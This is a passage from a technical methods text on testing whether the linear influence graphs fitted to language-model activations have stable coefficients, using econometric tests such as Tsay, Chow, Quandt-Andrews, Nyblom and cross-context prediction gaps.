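| Tsay | 77.0 | 100 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Keenan | 65.3 | 96.6 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| White | 91.5 | 100 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| McLeod-Li | 8.9 | 24.4 | 17.3 | 79.9 |

The tests that add terms to the prediction work very well when they have access to the switching variable, but are nearly useless without it. The McLeod-Li test on squared residuals shows the opposite pattern, and BDS also did well on the hidden switch. So if the model passes Tsay's test but its squared residuals are predictable, possible explanations include a gate outside the recorded units and changing noise.

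Tsay's test can also reject a model with correct coefficients when the variance of the noise changes. Bisaglia and Gerolimetto applied the test to series whose expected value is zero whatever their past, but whose variance rises with the square of the previous value. When this dependence was mild, the test rejected 14% of series of 100 steps and 30% of series of 1,000. When the dependence was strong, it rejected 48% and 88%.

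Lee and colleagues suggest using a covariance estimate that allows for changing variance. In the notation above, the statistic becomes

$$W = \Big(\sum_t v_t r_t\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\sum_t r_t^2\, v_t v_t^\top\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_t v_t r_t\Big),$$

which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. For the recorded gate and its single product, $W$ is about 57 over 400 steps. The correction therefore costs some power here, but the result is still far above the threshold of 3.84. For activation series, whose noise often changes with the text, this version is the better default.

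### Tests with a chosen switching variable

If the researcher suspects a particular gate, there is no need to test every product. Teräsvirta and Yang (2014), in *Linearity and Misspecification Tests for Vector Smooth Transition Regression Models*, consider a model whose coefficients move between two sets as a chosen variable $s_t$ rises:

$$x_t = B_1 w_t + G_t B_2 w_t + e_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is again the vector of all units, and $w_t$ contains the constant and the lagged values. The diagonal matrix $G_t$ has one logistic function, $\sigma(\gamma_i(s_t - c_i))$, for each target unit $i$. LSTM gates use the same function but apply it to a combination of many variables instead of the single $s_t$. If $\gamma_i$ is very large, the logistic function becomes a step and the coefficients jump when $s_t$ crosses $c_i$. The result is the threshold model for vector series that Tsay published in 1998.

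Testing this model directly is awkward, because $c_i$ has no meaning if the coefficients never switch, and the usual distribution theory then fails. Teräsvirta and Yang avoid the problem by replacing the logistic function with a polynomial in $s_t$. The added terms are then $w_t s_t$, $w_t s_t^2$ and so on, so the first-order version is Tsay's test with one factor of every product fixed. The researcher regresses the residuals of all $n$ units on $w_t$ and these terms. If $E$ and $\Xi$ are the matrices of residuals before and after this second regression, the statistic is

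$$T\,\big(n - \mathrm{tr}\big[(E^\top E)^{-1}\,\Xi^\top \Xi\big]\big).$$

With $m$ powers of $s_t$, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $mn(np+1)$ degrees of freedom. If $s_t$ is one of the lagged values, the linear model already includes the term $s_t$, so it drops out. In that case, a test with $m=1$ cannot detect a switch that affects only the constant, and Teräsvirta and Yang usually prefer $m=3$. Their theory does not strictly cover a sudden threshold, but the test still has power against one.

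In their simulations, each of five units had a coefficient of 0.7 on its own last value and ±0.2 on the others'. As a slow outside variable rose, these coefficients moved toward 0.8 and 0. The joint test of all five units rejected linearity in 55% of series of 100 steps and 99% of series of 250. At 250 steps, separate tests rejected it in 8% to 99.8% of series, depending on the unit. With strongly correlated noise and a more gradual switch, the joint test rejected linearity in 99.5% of series of 250 steps, while the best separate test did so in only 59%. The joint test can use noise shared between units. *A note on tests for nonlinearity in a vector time series* (1999) also found that a multivariate version of Tsay's test outperformed the single-series version, but its advantage there was clearest with weakly or moderately correlated noise.

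The joint test rejects correct models too often in short series. In a test with five units and 75 degrees of freedom, the chi-square version rejected a correct model 18.6% of the time at 50 steps and 5.9% at 500. Teräsvirta and Yang instead recommend Rao's F statistic, which rejected correct models at close to the intended rate in most of their designs.

In another version of the paper, Teräsvirta and Yang suggest testing the candidates for $s_t$ one at a time and choosing the one with the smallest p-value. If several p-values are similarly small, they advise fitting a model for each of those candidates and comparing the models. A weighted sum of candidates may also work as $s_t$, which matters for network gates that respond to many units.

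*A sequential test procedure for the choice of the number of regimes* (Bucci, 2024) tests, after a rejection, whether two sets of coefficients suffice or a third is needed. The procedure requires only that the mean of the noise be unpredictable, so the variance may change. But its statistic uses one average noise covariance, and the test can be inaccurate when the variance depends on the same products that the test adds.

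### When there are too many products

All these tests were designed for a few series. Pythia-160m, the model that Song and colleagues studied, has 768 values in each activation vector. With 20 lags, each target has 15,360 predictors and about 118 million products of those predictors. The F test needs more tokens than coefficients, so even Song and colleagues' 50 million tokens would be too few.

Irrelevant products also reduce power even when there are far fewer products than observations. When Bisaglia and Gerolimetto raised the number of lags from two to four, the number of products rose from 3 to 10, and the rejection rate of Tsay's test on the threshold series of 100 steps fell from 77% to 50%. If a gate adds 100 to a chi-square statistic, a test that also includes about 1,850 irrelevant products would miss the gate half the time.

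The simplest remedy is to choose candidate gates beforehand. A researcher studying negation might pick a unit that responds to "not", and one studying grammatical agreement might pick a unit that stays active between subject and verb. Each candidate requires at most 15,360 products per target, and far fewer if the researcher considers only one lag. The risk is that the real gate is not among the candidates.

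The earlier check of squared residuals against squared lagged values can narrow the search without any such guess, and it needs only one term per lagged value. Once it has identified a source, the researcher can test the product of that source with each of the 15,360 lagged values. Allowing for that many tests raises the 5% threshold for $F$ to about 22, but a gate as strong as the one in the example would produce an $F$ well above that. This approach can miss a gate whose source varies too little to noticeably affect the size of the residuals.

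Because of cases like the sign-flip gate, the search should include units that have no edge into the target.

#### Principal components

Another option is to replace the lagged values with a smaller number of principal components and form products of those. With 50 components there are only 1,275 products. Psaradakis and Vavra (2014) used principal components to shrink a multivariate Tsay test in *On testing for nonlinearity in multivariate time series*, and in their simulations this caused no systematic loss of power or excess of false alarms. But the leading principal components are the directions with the highest variance, so the first 50 might leave out a gate that varies very little but has a large effect.

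Castle and Hendry avoid cross products by adding $z^2$, $z^3$ and $z e^{-|z|}$ for each component $z$. Ten variables then need 30 extra terms, compared with 275 for all two-way and three-way products, and thirty variables need 90 instead of 5,425. This works when the original variables are correlated, because each component mixes several of them and its square contains their products. For example, if two components are proportional to $a+b$ and $a-b$, the difference between their squares is proportional to $ab$.

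If the variables are uncorrelated, however, each component is usually just one of the variables, so its square contains no product of different variables. Castle and Hendry acknowledge that the version with squares then has no power against a nonlinearity that is purely a cross product. They think this case has limited practical relevance, which may be fair for economic data. But the on/off gate in the worked example is such a case. Its components are $x$, $g$ and $y$, and the terms $z^3$ and $z e^{-|z|}$ don't help because they also involve only one variable at a time.

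#### Random features

Using random hidden units keeps the number of added terms fixed however many units the network has, but makes the test less likely to detect any particular product as the network grows. If each feature is the square of a random weighted sum of all 15,360 lagged values, and those values are independent and normally distributed, one feature explains on average about one part in 118 million of the variance of a given product. A thousand features would explain almost none of it. Random features are more useful when each combines only a few units, or when many pairs of units interact at once.

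#### Penalised regression

A lasso can search a large set of products, but the researcher must then test the selected ones on separate texts. Among 1,000 irrelevant products, the largest $F$ statistic for a single product is typically about 11 or 12, so a selected product will often look significant on the data used to select it. On new text, the $F$ statistic for the selected products has its usual distribution, provided the linear model is refitted on that text.

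Splitting the data leaves fewer steps for each stage. The lasso can also miss a gate that depends weakly on many units, because the penalty may remove each small product even if their sum matters. When several products are highly correlated, the lasso may keep the wrong one. A unit that copies the gate could then appear to be the gate, and the test on new text would confirm the wrong choice, because the copy predicts the target equally well there.

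## Testing whether coefficients change along the sequence

Tsay's test works only if the recorded units include the gate or something correlated with it. But if the gate stays in one state for hundreds of tokens, the coefficients differ between stretches of the sequence, and a researcher can detect this without recording the gate. Economists call such a change a structural break and have tested for it since 1960.

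### Drift, unit roots and changing coefficients

Activations can be non-stationary because their mean or variance drifts, because they have a unit root, or because the coefficients change. Of these, only changing coefficients directly contradict a constant influence graph.

A drifting mean can still produce false edges. For example, suppose two unrelated units have independent noise of variance 1, and their means both rise from 0 to 1 halfway through every text. A one-lag model with a single constant per unit gives each unit a slope of 0.17 on the other's previous value, although the true coefficients are zero throughout. Subtracting the average activation at each position, computed over many texts, removes both edges. If only the noise variance drifts, the problem is again limited to the standard errors.

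A series has a unit root if it retains every past shock at full strength, as in $x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t$. An LSTM cell whose forget gate stays at 1 behaves like this. Its coefficient is always 1, which is compatible with a constant graph, but the usual significance thresholds are no longer valid. Regressing one such series on another, unrelated one often gives a slope that looks significant.

Two standard tests address unit roots. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test (ADF) regresses the change in a series on its previous level and its recent changes,

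$$\Delta x_t = c + \phi\, x_{t-1} + \sum_{k} \delta_k\, \Delta x_{t-k} + e_t ,$$

and its null hypothesis is that $\phi = 0$, which means a unit root. The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, has stationarity as its null hypothesis. It rejects when the running sum of the deviations from the mean wanders too far from zero.

Both tests examine one series at a time, so neither checks whether $x$ has a constant effect on $y$. In the worked example, $y$ has mean zero and no autocorrelation whatever the gate does. The ADF test will reject a unit root and the KPSS test will usually not reject stationarity, even if the gate closes for good halfway through. The ADF test also has little power for slow features. A feature with a coefficient of 0.999 on its previous value is stationary, but in a 1,000-token text the test will rarely distinguish it from one with a unit root.

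A truly stationary process could still have a gate. Barnett and Seth (2019) set out the theory behind Granger analysis in *Inferring the temporal structure of directed functional connectivity in neural systems*. A process with a constant mean and constant autocovariances that also meets a further technical condition equals a weighted sum of its own past, with constant weights, plus noise uncorrelated with that past. This also holds for a process with a gate that opens and closes at random. For the on/off gate, the constant weight is the pooled slope of 0.5.

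### The Chow test for a known break

Suppose now that the on/off gate stays open for 200 steps and then closed for 200, and that the researcher knows when it switched but has not recorded it. The Chow test compares one fit to the whole series with separate fits to its two parts. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the statistic as

$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{SSR} - \mathrm{SSR}_1 - \mathrm{SSR}_2)/k}{(\mathrm{SSR}_1 + \mathrm{SSR}_2)/(T - 2k)} ,$$

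where SSR is the sum of squared residuals from the single fit, $\mathrm{SSR}_1$ and $\mathrm{SSR}_2$ are those from the separate fits, and $k$ is the number of coefficients. If the coefficients are constant, $F$ approximately follows an F distribution with $k$ and $T - 2k$ degrees of freedom.

The sum of squares falls from about 500 to about 400, as in Tsay's test with the recorded gate, so $F$ is again about 100 when the slope is the only coefficient. If the model also has a constant, $k$ is 2 and $F$ is about 50, compared with a threshold of 3.0.

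We get the same $F$ by adding to the linear model the product of each predictor with a variable that is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The Chow test is therefore a product test like those in the previous section, with this step variable in place of the recorded gate. To test for a gradual change, we can use the smooth-transition test with token position as the switching variable.

The result depends on where the researcher splits the sequence, and $F$ falls to about 28 if the split is at step 100 instead of 200. The researcher must also choose the split without using the data, for example by placing it where a user's question ends and the model's answer begins. Hansen (1992) warns against choosing it from a plot, because the researcher will tend to pick the point where chance makes the two parts look most different, and the usual threshold assumes the split was not chosen that way. He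 adds that a date can seem independent of the data when it is not. Economists regard the oil shock of 1974 as a natural break, but they know this because output slowed afterwards.

### The Quandt-Andrews test for an unknown break

If the researcher doesn't know where the break is, they can compute the Chow statistic for every split and take the largest:

$$\mathrm{QLR} = \max_{0.15\,T \,\le\, m \,\le\, 0.85\,T} F(m) .$$

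The range leaves out the ends of the series, where one of the two fits would have too few steps. Richard Quandt proposed the idea in 1960, but for three decades nobody had a usable distribution for the maximum. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) covers this test and related ones for a wide class of models.

Searching for the break raises the 5% threshold. For one coefficient, Zivot gives 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a known break. For ten coefficients, the threshold for $k \cdot \mathrm{QLR}$ is 27.03 instead of 18.3. In a corrigendum, Andrews (2003) reports that the 1993 table's values for eight coefficients are too small, so a nominal 5% test with the usual 15% trimming rejects 8.4% of the time.

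In the worked example, the maximum is again about 100, close to step 200. But a clear maximum does not prove there was a single break. Zivot simulated 200 steps in which a slope jumped from 1 to 3 after step 100, and the largest $F$ was 374, at step 101. In another simulated series, the slope drifted by small random amounts, and the largest $F$ was 113, at step 77, although there was no distinct break there.

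The test is much weaker when a gate switches repeatedly. If the gate switches every 50 steps over the same 400 steps, every split has both open and closed steps on each side. At the best split, the gate adds only about 6 to $F$. Averaging the $F$ statistics over all splits, or averaging an exponential function of them, can give more power than taking the maximum, but doesn't locate the break.

### CUSUM and Nyblom's test

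The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, adds up prediction errors as the series goes along. At each step the researcher fits the model to all earlier steps, predicts the next value, and divides the error by a factor that allows for the uncertainty of the fit:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{y_t - \hat\beta_{t-1}^\top w_t}{\sqrt{1 + w_t^\top \big(\sum_{s<t} w_s w_s^\top\big)^{-1} w_t}}, \qquad \mathrm{CUSUM}_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma} \sum_{s \le t} \tilde r_s .$$

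$w_t$ again contains the constant and the lagged values, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scaled errors. If the model starts predicting too high or too low on average, the sum moves steadily away from zero.

The CUSUM does not detect the gate closing in the worked example. After the gate closes, the model's predictions still include an effect of $x$, so its errors grow. But $x$ is positive as often as negative, so the errors still average zero. Hansen describes the CUSUM as essentially a test of the constant. It can detect a changed slope only if the source has a nonzero mean, as the features of many sparse autoencoders do. A companion test sums squared errors and mainly tests for changes in noise variance.

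Nyblom's test, in the form that Hansen gives, instead multiplies each residual by the predictor whose coefficient is in question. For a predictor with value $\ell_t$ at step $t$, the running sum and the test statistic are

$$S_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_s\, r_s, \qquad L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2}{T \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\ell_t r_t)^2} .$$

The residuals $r_t$ come from one fit to the whole series, so $S_T$ is zero. If the coefficient is constant, $S_t$ fluctuates around zero at earlier positions. The test rejects constancy at the 5% level when $L$ exceeds 0.470, and Hansen suggests a threshold of 0.5 as a rule of thumb.

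In the worked example, $\ell_t$ is $x_{t-1}$. While the gate is open, the pooled slope of 0.5 is too low, so each step adds 0.5 to the sum on average. The sum climbs to about 100 at step 200, then falls back to zero while the gate is closed. With a constant coefficient and the same overall noise, the sum at step 200 would have a standard deviation of 11. $L$ averages 4.9, far above the threshold.

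For a model that contains only a constant, $L$ is the same as the KPSS statistic without its correction for autocorrelation. KPSS misses a changing slope because it never multiplies the deviations by a lagged source.

Nyblom's test needs no break point, and its denominator allows for residuals whose size depends on the predictors. To test several coefficients together, the researcher puts the products $\ell_t r_t$ in a vector $f_t$, takes its running sum $S_t$, and computes

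$$L_c = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^\top V^{-1} S_t, \qquad V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t f_t^\top .$$

The 5% threshold is 0.749 for two parameters and 4.52 for twenty, the most Hansen's table covers. He recommends the joint test when there are many coefficients, because some of the individual tests will reject by chance. The thresholds do not apply to predictors with a unit root or a trend.

A change in the noise can hide a change in a coefficient. Hansen examined yearly growth in US output from 1889 to 1987. The coefficient of growth on its previous value was −0.12 before 1930, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947, and 0.05 afterwards, yet $L$ for this coefficient was only 0.19. He then simulated series with these shifts and tested them at the 10% level. With constant noise, the test detected the changing coefficient 30% of the time. When the noise variance also shifted as it had in the data, the detection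 rate fell to 11%, the same as for series in which nothing changed. These series had fewer than 100 steps, and the test would have more power on longer ones. But activations may well combine both kinds of change, so a researcher should first divide out any clear differences in noise between parts of the text.

### Gates that switch too quickly

If the gate changes at every step, any long stretch contains about as many open steps as closed ones. The slope is then close to 0.5 in every part of the series, and the running sum doesn't tend to rise or fall. The table gives the average results over 400 steps, with the slope as the only coefficient.

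| On/off gate | Chow $F$, split at step 200 | Nyblom $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 200 steps, then closed for 200 | 100 | 4.9 |
| Switches at random, about every 20 steps | 5 | 0.6 |
| Redrawn at every step | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 5% threshold | 3.9 | 0.47 |

When the gate is redrawn at every step, Nyblom's test rejects about 5% of the time, as it would for a correct model. The Chow test rejects about 10% of the time, but only because the residuals are larger when $x$ is far from zero. Neither rate rises as the series gets longer.

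When a gate switches about every 20 steps, Nyblom's test rejects constant coefficients a little under half the time, because by chance the gate is often open for more of one part of the series than another. A longer series doesn't help either, because these imbalances average out as fast as the noise does. The tests gain power with length only if the coefficient's average over a fixed share of the series differs from its average over the rest.

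### Evidence from two language models

*Priors in Time* is the most direct study of how language model activations change along a text. It examines the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile and reports two measures that depend on token position.

The first measure is autocorrelation, which here means the cosine similarity between the activation vector at one token and the vector 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary series this similarity depends only on the lag, but in both models it also depended on the token's position.

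The other measure is intrinsic dimension. For a given position $t$, the researchers took the activation vectors at that position from many texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

$$\hat d_t = \frac{1}{\text{mean over pairs } i \ne j \text{ of } \big(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)}\big)^2} ,$$

where $x_t^{(i)}$ is the vector from text $i$. If the vectors spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the result is $k$. The dimension rose steadily with position in both models.

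The researchers built surrogates, which are altered versions of the data without the dependence on position, to show what stationary data would look like. For the dimension, they shuffled the tokens within each text, and the result was nearly constant. For the autocorrelation, they replaced every similarity at a given lag with the average over all positions, so the autocorrelation at each lag is constant by construction. The second surrogate therefore allows a visual comparison but doesn't measure how much variation could occur by chance.

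These results are good evidence that the activations are not stationary, but they don't isolate changing coefficients. The paper doesn't mention subtracting the mean activation for either measure, so a mean that drifts with position could affect both. As mentioned earlier, a constant-coefficient model can also produce the rising dimension in its first steps. To address both points, a researcher could subtract the mean at each position, fit the fixed-lag model, and use it to simulate many sets of activation sequences, starting from real activations and adding resampled residuals. If the measures changed more with position in the real texts than in nearly all the simulated sets, that would be evidence against the constant-coefficient model.

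One result in the paper might seem to favour a fixed-lag model. The 500 preceding tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector. However, this figure comes from projecting each vector onto the space spanned by the earlier ones,

$$x_t \approx \sum_{k=1}^{500} a_{t,k}\, x_{t-k} ,$$

with a new set of 500 weights $a_{t,k}$ for every token in every text. The projection also chooses the weights after seeing $x_t$, so it is not a prediction. Some of the fit is automatic. Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would already capture about 22% of a random vector.

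Projecting each vector onto the previous two can explain a high share of the variance even if the coefficients are unstable. Suppose each vector is $a_t x_{t-1} + b_t x_{t-2}$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are random numbers with mean zero, redrawn at every token. The projection then explains 100% of the variance, but the best constant coefficients are zero and explain none of it.

The researchers also trained a module that uses attention to rebuild each activation in Gemma-2-2B from earlier ones, so its weights, too, vary from token to token. It explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text, even though it used the current activation to choose the weights. A fixed-lag model has a different form and could in principle do better, but 80% is not a realistic guide to how well it would predict.

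### Sliding windows and fits at each position

A researcher can estimate the coefficients separately in different parts of the sequence and plot them, instead of testing for a change. With a single series, the researcher usually uses a sliding window, fitting the model to steps 1 to $h$, then to steps 2 to $h+1$, and so on.

A larger $h$ makes the slope estimate less noisy but blurs changes in the slope. In the worked example, the standard error of the slope is about $1/\sqrt{h}$, or 0.2 for a window of 25 steps and 0.1 for a window of 100. But with the longer window, a sudden switch appears as a gradual fall in the estimated slope from 1 to 0 over 100 steps. If the gate alternates every 50 steps, a window of 100 always contains 50 open steps and 50 closed ones, so the estimate stays near 0.5 and the plot shows no sign of a gate.

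Economists usually have to accept this compromise, because there is only one history of US output. A neural network can process as many texts as the researcher likes. The researcher can therefore estimate the coefficients at a single position $t$ by treating each of $N$ texts as one observation:

$$\hat\beta_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{(i)} w_t^{(i)\top}\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{(i)}\, y_t^{(i)} .$$

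If the gate closes after step 200 in every text, estimating the slope at each position from 1,000 texts gives a standard error of about 0.03, and a plot of the estimates by position shows the switch at the correct step.

This approach also avoids the problem with unit roots. If the texts are independent, so are the observations at a given position, and ordinary regression theory applies even to a unit that accumulates its input without decay. *Priors in Time* also compares texts at a fixed position to estimate intrinsic dimension.

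Position-wise fits suit effects that depend on position itself, such as an attention head that gives each of the $t$ tokens available at position $t$ a weight of $1/t$. If the vectors it reads are independent from token to token with constant variance, a pooled fit to tokens 2 to 100 gives a coefficient of about 0.04. This is four times the true weight at token 100 and less than a tenth of the true weight at token 2.

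The main difficulty is getting enough texts, since each position needs more texts than the model has coefficients. Song and colleagues' model has 61,441 coefficients per feature. If their 50 million tokens were 50,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, no position would have enough data for an ordinary fit. The researcher can restrict the model to a small group of units, or combine neighbouring positions and lose some resolution. The positions must also be comparable. If some texts start at the beginning of a document and others in the middle, position 10 is the tenth token of the document in some texts and a much later token in others.

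Alternatively, a flexible model can learn how the coefficients change if it receives position as an input. Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, simulated ten series over 900 steps and replaced all the coefficients at steps 300 and 600. They trained a network to predict each series and used its derivatives with respect to the lagged values as measures of influence. For the two target series they plotted, the derivatives showed the three periods clearly when the network received the time step as an input, but did not show them otherwise. So a nonlinear model can also average over changing influence if it lacks the variable that tracks the change. They also found that adding time could slightly reduce accuracy when the structure was constant. They judged the changes by eye, without a significance threshold.

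All position-wise methods can miss gates that depend on content. If the gate closes at a different token in each text, and is open in half of the texts at each position, the estimated slope is 0.5 at every position. A sliding window within one text could still show the change if the gate stays in one state for long enough.

If the researcher suspects that a particular event operates the gate, they can align the texts at that event instead of at their first token. To study negation, for example, they could number tokens from the word "not" and fit the model at each distance after it. If "not" reverses an influence for the next few tokens, the coefficient will change sign at those distances, even if the word appears early in some texts and late in others.

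## Prediction gaps between input contexts

A gate that depends on content can open at a different token in every text, so fits by position may miss it. A researcher who has some idea of which inputs operate the gate can instead group the data by kind of text and check whether coefficients fitted on one kind predict another as well as that kind's own coefficients do. Song and colleagues use a single set of coefficients for the whole Pile, so their fit needs this check.

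### Filling in the error table

1. Divide the data into contexts before fitting anything. A context could be a source of text, such as legal documents or email, or it could be the five tokens after the word "not". The rule must not use the target's own activation at the step to be predicted.
2. Divide each context into training texts and test texts, and keep every text whole. A text repeats its own names and phrases, so if half of its tokens were in the training set, the test would reward coefficients that fit the peculiarities of that text.
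3. Fit the model with the same units and lags in each context, and once more on the pool of all contexts. Every fit should have the same number of training tokens, because a fit with more data predicts better for that reason alone.
4. Compute the mean squared one-step error of every fit on the test texts of every context, separately for each target unit. An average over hundreds of targets could hide one gated target.

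The prediction errors form a table with a row for each set of coefficients and a column for each test context. Within a column, the context gap is the error with coefficients fitted to another context minus the error with coefficients fitted to the test context itself.

### The excess error from borrowed coefficients

We can calculate the size of the gap. Let $w_t$ again contain the constant and the lagged values, and let $a$ and $b$ be the best linear coefficients for a target $y_t$ in contexts A and B. In context B we can write $y_t = b^\top w_t + e_t$. Least squares makes $e_t$ uncorrelated with every regressor, so $E_B[w_t e_t] = 0$ even if the true relationship is not linear. With A's coefficients, the prediction error in B is $e_t + (b-a)^\top w_t$, and its mean square is

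$$E_B[e_t^2] + 2\,(b-a)^\top E_B[w_t e_t] + (b-a)^\top E_B[w_t w_t^\top]\,(b-a).$$

The first term is the error of B's own fit, and the middle term is zero. The excess error is therefore

$$(a-b)^\top S_B\,(a-b), \qquad S_B = E_B[w_t w_t^\top].$$

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) derive the finite-sample version in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*. In this version, the coefficients are estimates and the middle term is only close to zero.

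With a single regressor of mean zero, the excess is the squared difference between the slopes times the regressor's variance in B. If a source hardly varies in B, the gap can therefore be tiny even when the slopes are very different. For example, a feature that responds to "appeals" may never be active in code. The researcher then can't tell from the table whether its edge to "affirmed" would hold in code, even if the gap is small. Because $S_A$ and $S_B$ differ, the gap can also be large in one direction and small in the other, so the researcher needs both gaps.

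Correlated regressors can also hide a difference between contexts. Suppose two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The target depends on the first unit in context A and on the second in context B, with weight 1 in both cases. The two influence graphs share no edge into the target, but using A's coefficients to predict the target in B raises the mean squared error by only 0.02.

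The researcher can examine a single edge by fixing its coefficient at A's value $a_j$ and refitting all the other coefficients in B. This raises the error by $(a_j - b_j)^2 v_j$, where $v_j$ is the part of regressor $j$'s variance in B that the other regressors cannot predict.

### The on/off gate

In the worked example, the source and the noise each have variance 1. Suppose the gate is open throughout one context and closed throughout the other, and the pool contains equal amounts of each.

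| Coefficients from | Slope of $x$ | Error in "on" context | Error in "off" context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On" context | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Off" context | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pool | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Coefficients from the "on" context give an error of 2 in the "off" context, where an error of 1 is attainable. The formula gives the same excess error of 1, since $(1-0)^2 \times 1 = 1$.

The pooled model has an error of 1.25 in both contexts, which is 0.25 higher than the error of 1 that a refit achieves in the same context. A researcher who computed only the last row would see the two equal errors but not this gap, and might conclude that the pooled model suits both contexts equally well.

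The pooled errors are equal only because the contexts are equally common. If 90% of the pool came from the "on" context, the pooled slope would be 0.9, and the errors would be 1.01 in the "on" context and 1.81 in the "off" context. A pooled fit tends to match the common context more closely, so the researcher should check the rare ones most carefully. The source's variance has a similar effect. If the contexts are equally common but the source has variance 4 in the "on" context and 1 in the "off" context, the pooled slope is 0.8.

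With the sign-flip gate, the pooled slope is 0 and the pooled error is 2 in both contexts. Each context's own fit has an error of 1, and using the other context's slope raises the error to 5. Pfister and colleagues use nearly the same example, with a slope of 1 for 100 steps and −1 for the next 100. They point out that plotting the residuals from the pooled fit against time shows no pattern. Plotting them against the predictor separately for each half shows a slope of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second.

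### Gaps and differences without a gate

Suppose the coefficients are the same everywhere, but the noise has variance 1 in prose and 4 in code. Every row of the table then shows an error of 1 for prose and 4 for code, whichever coefficients the researcher uses. The raw error is four times as large in code, but the errors within each column are equal, and the influence graph may be correct.

A curved relationship can produce a real gap even without a gate. For example, suppose that in every context the source acts on the target with weight 1 while it lies between −1 and 1, and the effect stays at its limit outside that range. If the source is normally distributed, the fitted slope equals the share of steps on which the source is inside the range. Two contexts that differ only in the source's standard deviation, 0.5 in one and 2 in the other, therefore have slopes of 0.95 and 0.38. Using the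 0.95 slope in thefitted model for the second context adds 1.31 to the error.

The next table compares four cases. In each, the noise has variance 1 unless stated otherwise and the two contexts are equally common.

| What differs between contexts 1 and 2 | Pooled fit's error | Own fit's error | Context gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open, gate closed | 1.25, 1.25 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Gate +1, gate −1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
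| Noise variance 1, noise variance 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Saturating effect, narrow and wide source | 1.07, 1.16 | 1.00, 1.15 | 0.07, below 0.01 |

Comparing the pooled fit's raw errors gives the wrong answer in the first three rows. The gap is correct in all four, appearing exactly when no single linear model fits both contexts, but it doesn't show why none fits. To distinguish saturation from a gate, the researcher can refit both contexts using only steps where the source falls in the same narrow range. In the last row, both slopes would then be 1, whereas with a gate they would still differ.

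A gap can also come from the constant. If an unrecorded input raises a unit's average in one context, the pooled constant is wrong there even though all the edges are right. Giving each context its own constant in the pooled fit removes this part of the gap.

In a transformer, a gap can also come from the text, because same-layer edges depend on word sequences, which vary between kinds of text. A gap between travel writing and code means one graph can't describe both, but it is not evidence of a gate inside the network. As a control, the researcher can fill in the same table for the stored word embeddings, where any gap must come from the text.

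### Why not to split by outcome

The contexts so far have been kinds of input. If we instead compare the steps or texts on which the network succeeded with those on which it failed, the selection itself can change the coefficients, because the outcome depends partly on the residuals.

Suppose $y_t = x_{t-1} + e_t$ at every step, with no gate, and count a step as a success when $y_t$ is more than one standard deviation above its mean. The fitted slope is 0.33 among the successes and 0.77 among the failures, although the true effect is 1 in both groups. A success with a small $x$ requires a large $e$, so $x$ and $e$ are negatively correlated among the successes, which lowers the slope. The same correlation occurs among the failures, but it is weaker.

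Selecting steps by any feature of their past does not change the linear model's coefficients if the model is right and nothing in the past predicts the average residual. But the current token is not part of the past, and in a neural network it determines much of the residual. Selecting steps by a context such as "the current token is a noun" can therefore change the coefficients, just as selecting by an outcome can.

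Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, simulated a network with known connections and split the data by trial outcome. The network is a six-unit nonlinear model of a two-choice decision. Two sensorimotor units, one for left and one for right, compete, two motor units carry out the choice, one unit inhibits, and one monitors uncertainty. They ran 2,000 trials for each level of sensory evidence, from none to fully clear, and estimated Granger influence in sliding windows. A trial was correct if the sensorimotor unit on the side with the stronger input reached a threshold first.

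The graphs differed between correct and error trials. With weak evidence and a 100 ms window about half a second after the stimulus appeared, the influence between the inhibitory unit and the uncertainty unit was below 0.5 on correct trials and about 1.9 on error trials. Around the moment of decision, the right sensorimotor unit influenced the left one only on correct trials, and the inhibitory unit influenced the left sensorimotor unit only on error trials. Clearer evidence and longer windows did not reveal the connections between the inhibitory and uncertainty units, or from them to the sensorimotor units.

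Asadpour and Wong-Lin combined the graphs from both outcomes and recovered most of the true connections. The combined graph also had spurious edges, which they attribute mainly to indirect influences, and lacked some real connections, which they attribute to low activity. We would expect these missing connections from the excess-error formula, since a source that barely varies has little measurable effect on its target.

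The model's wiring is identical on correct and error trials, so different connections cannot explain the differences between the graphs. Some of the differences probably reflect the nonlinearity, because a unit that has lost the competition responds differently from one that has won. Others may come from sorting trials by outcome, which also sorts the noise, because noise largely decides which unit reaches the threshold first when evidence is near zero. The study does not separate these explanations. Splitting trials by evidence level would avoid this selection effect, because the experimenter sets the evidence before the trial begins. For the same reason, splitting a language model's inputs by question type is safer than splitting them by whether the model answered correctly.

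### Changed dynamics or changed inputs

Even a genuine context gap does not show which part of the system changes. The units may influence each other differently in the two contexts, or they may receive different inputs and process them in the same way.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, studied this question in recordings from two monkeys. The animals watched moving coloured dots and reported either the main colour or the main direction of motion, depending on a cue. The model described the population by a small hidden state

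$$s_t = F s_{t-1} + G u_t ,$$

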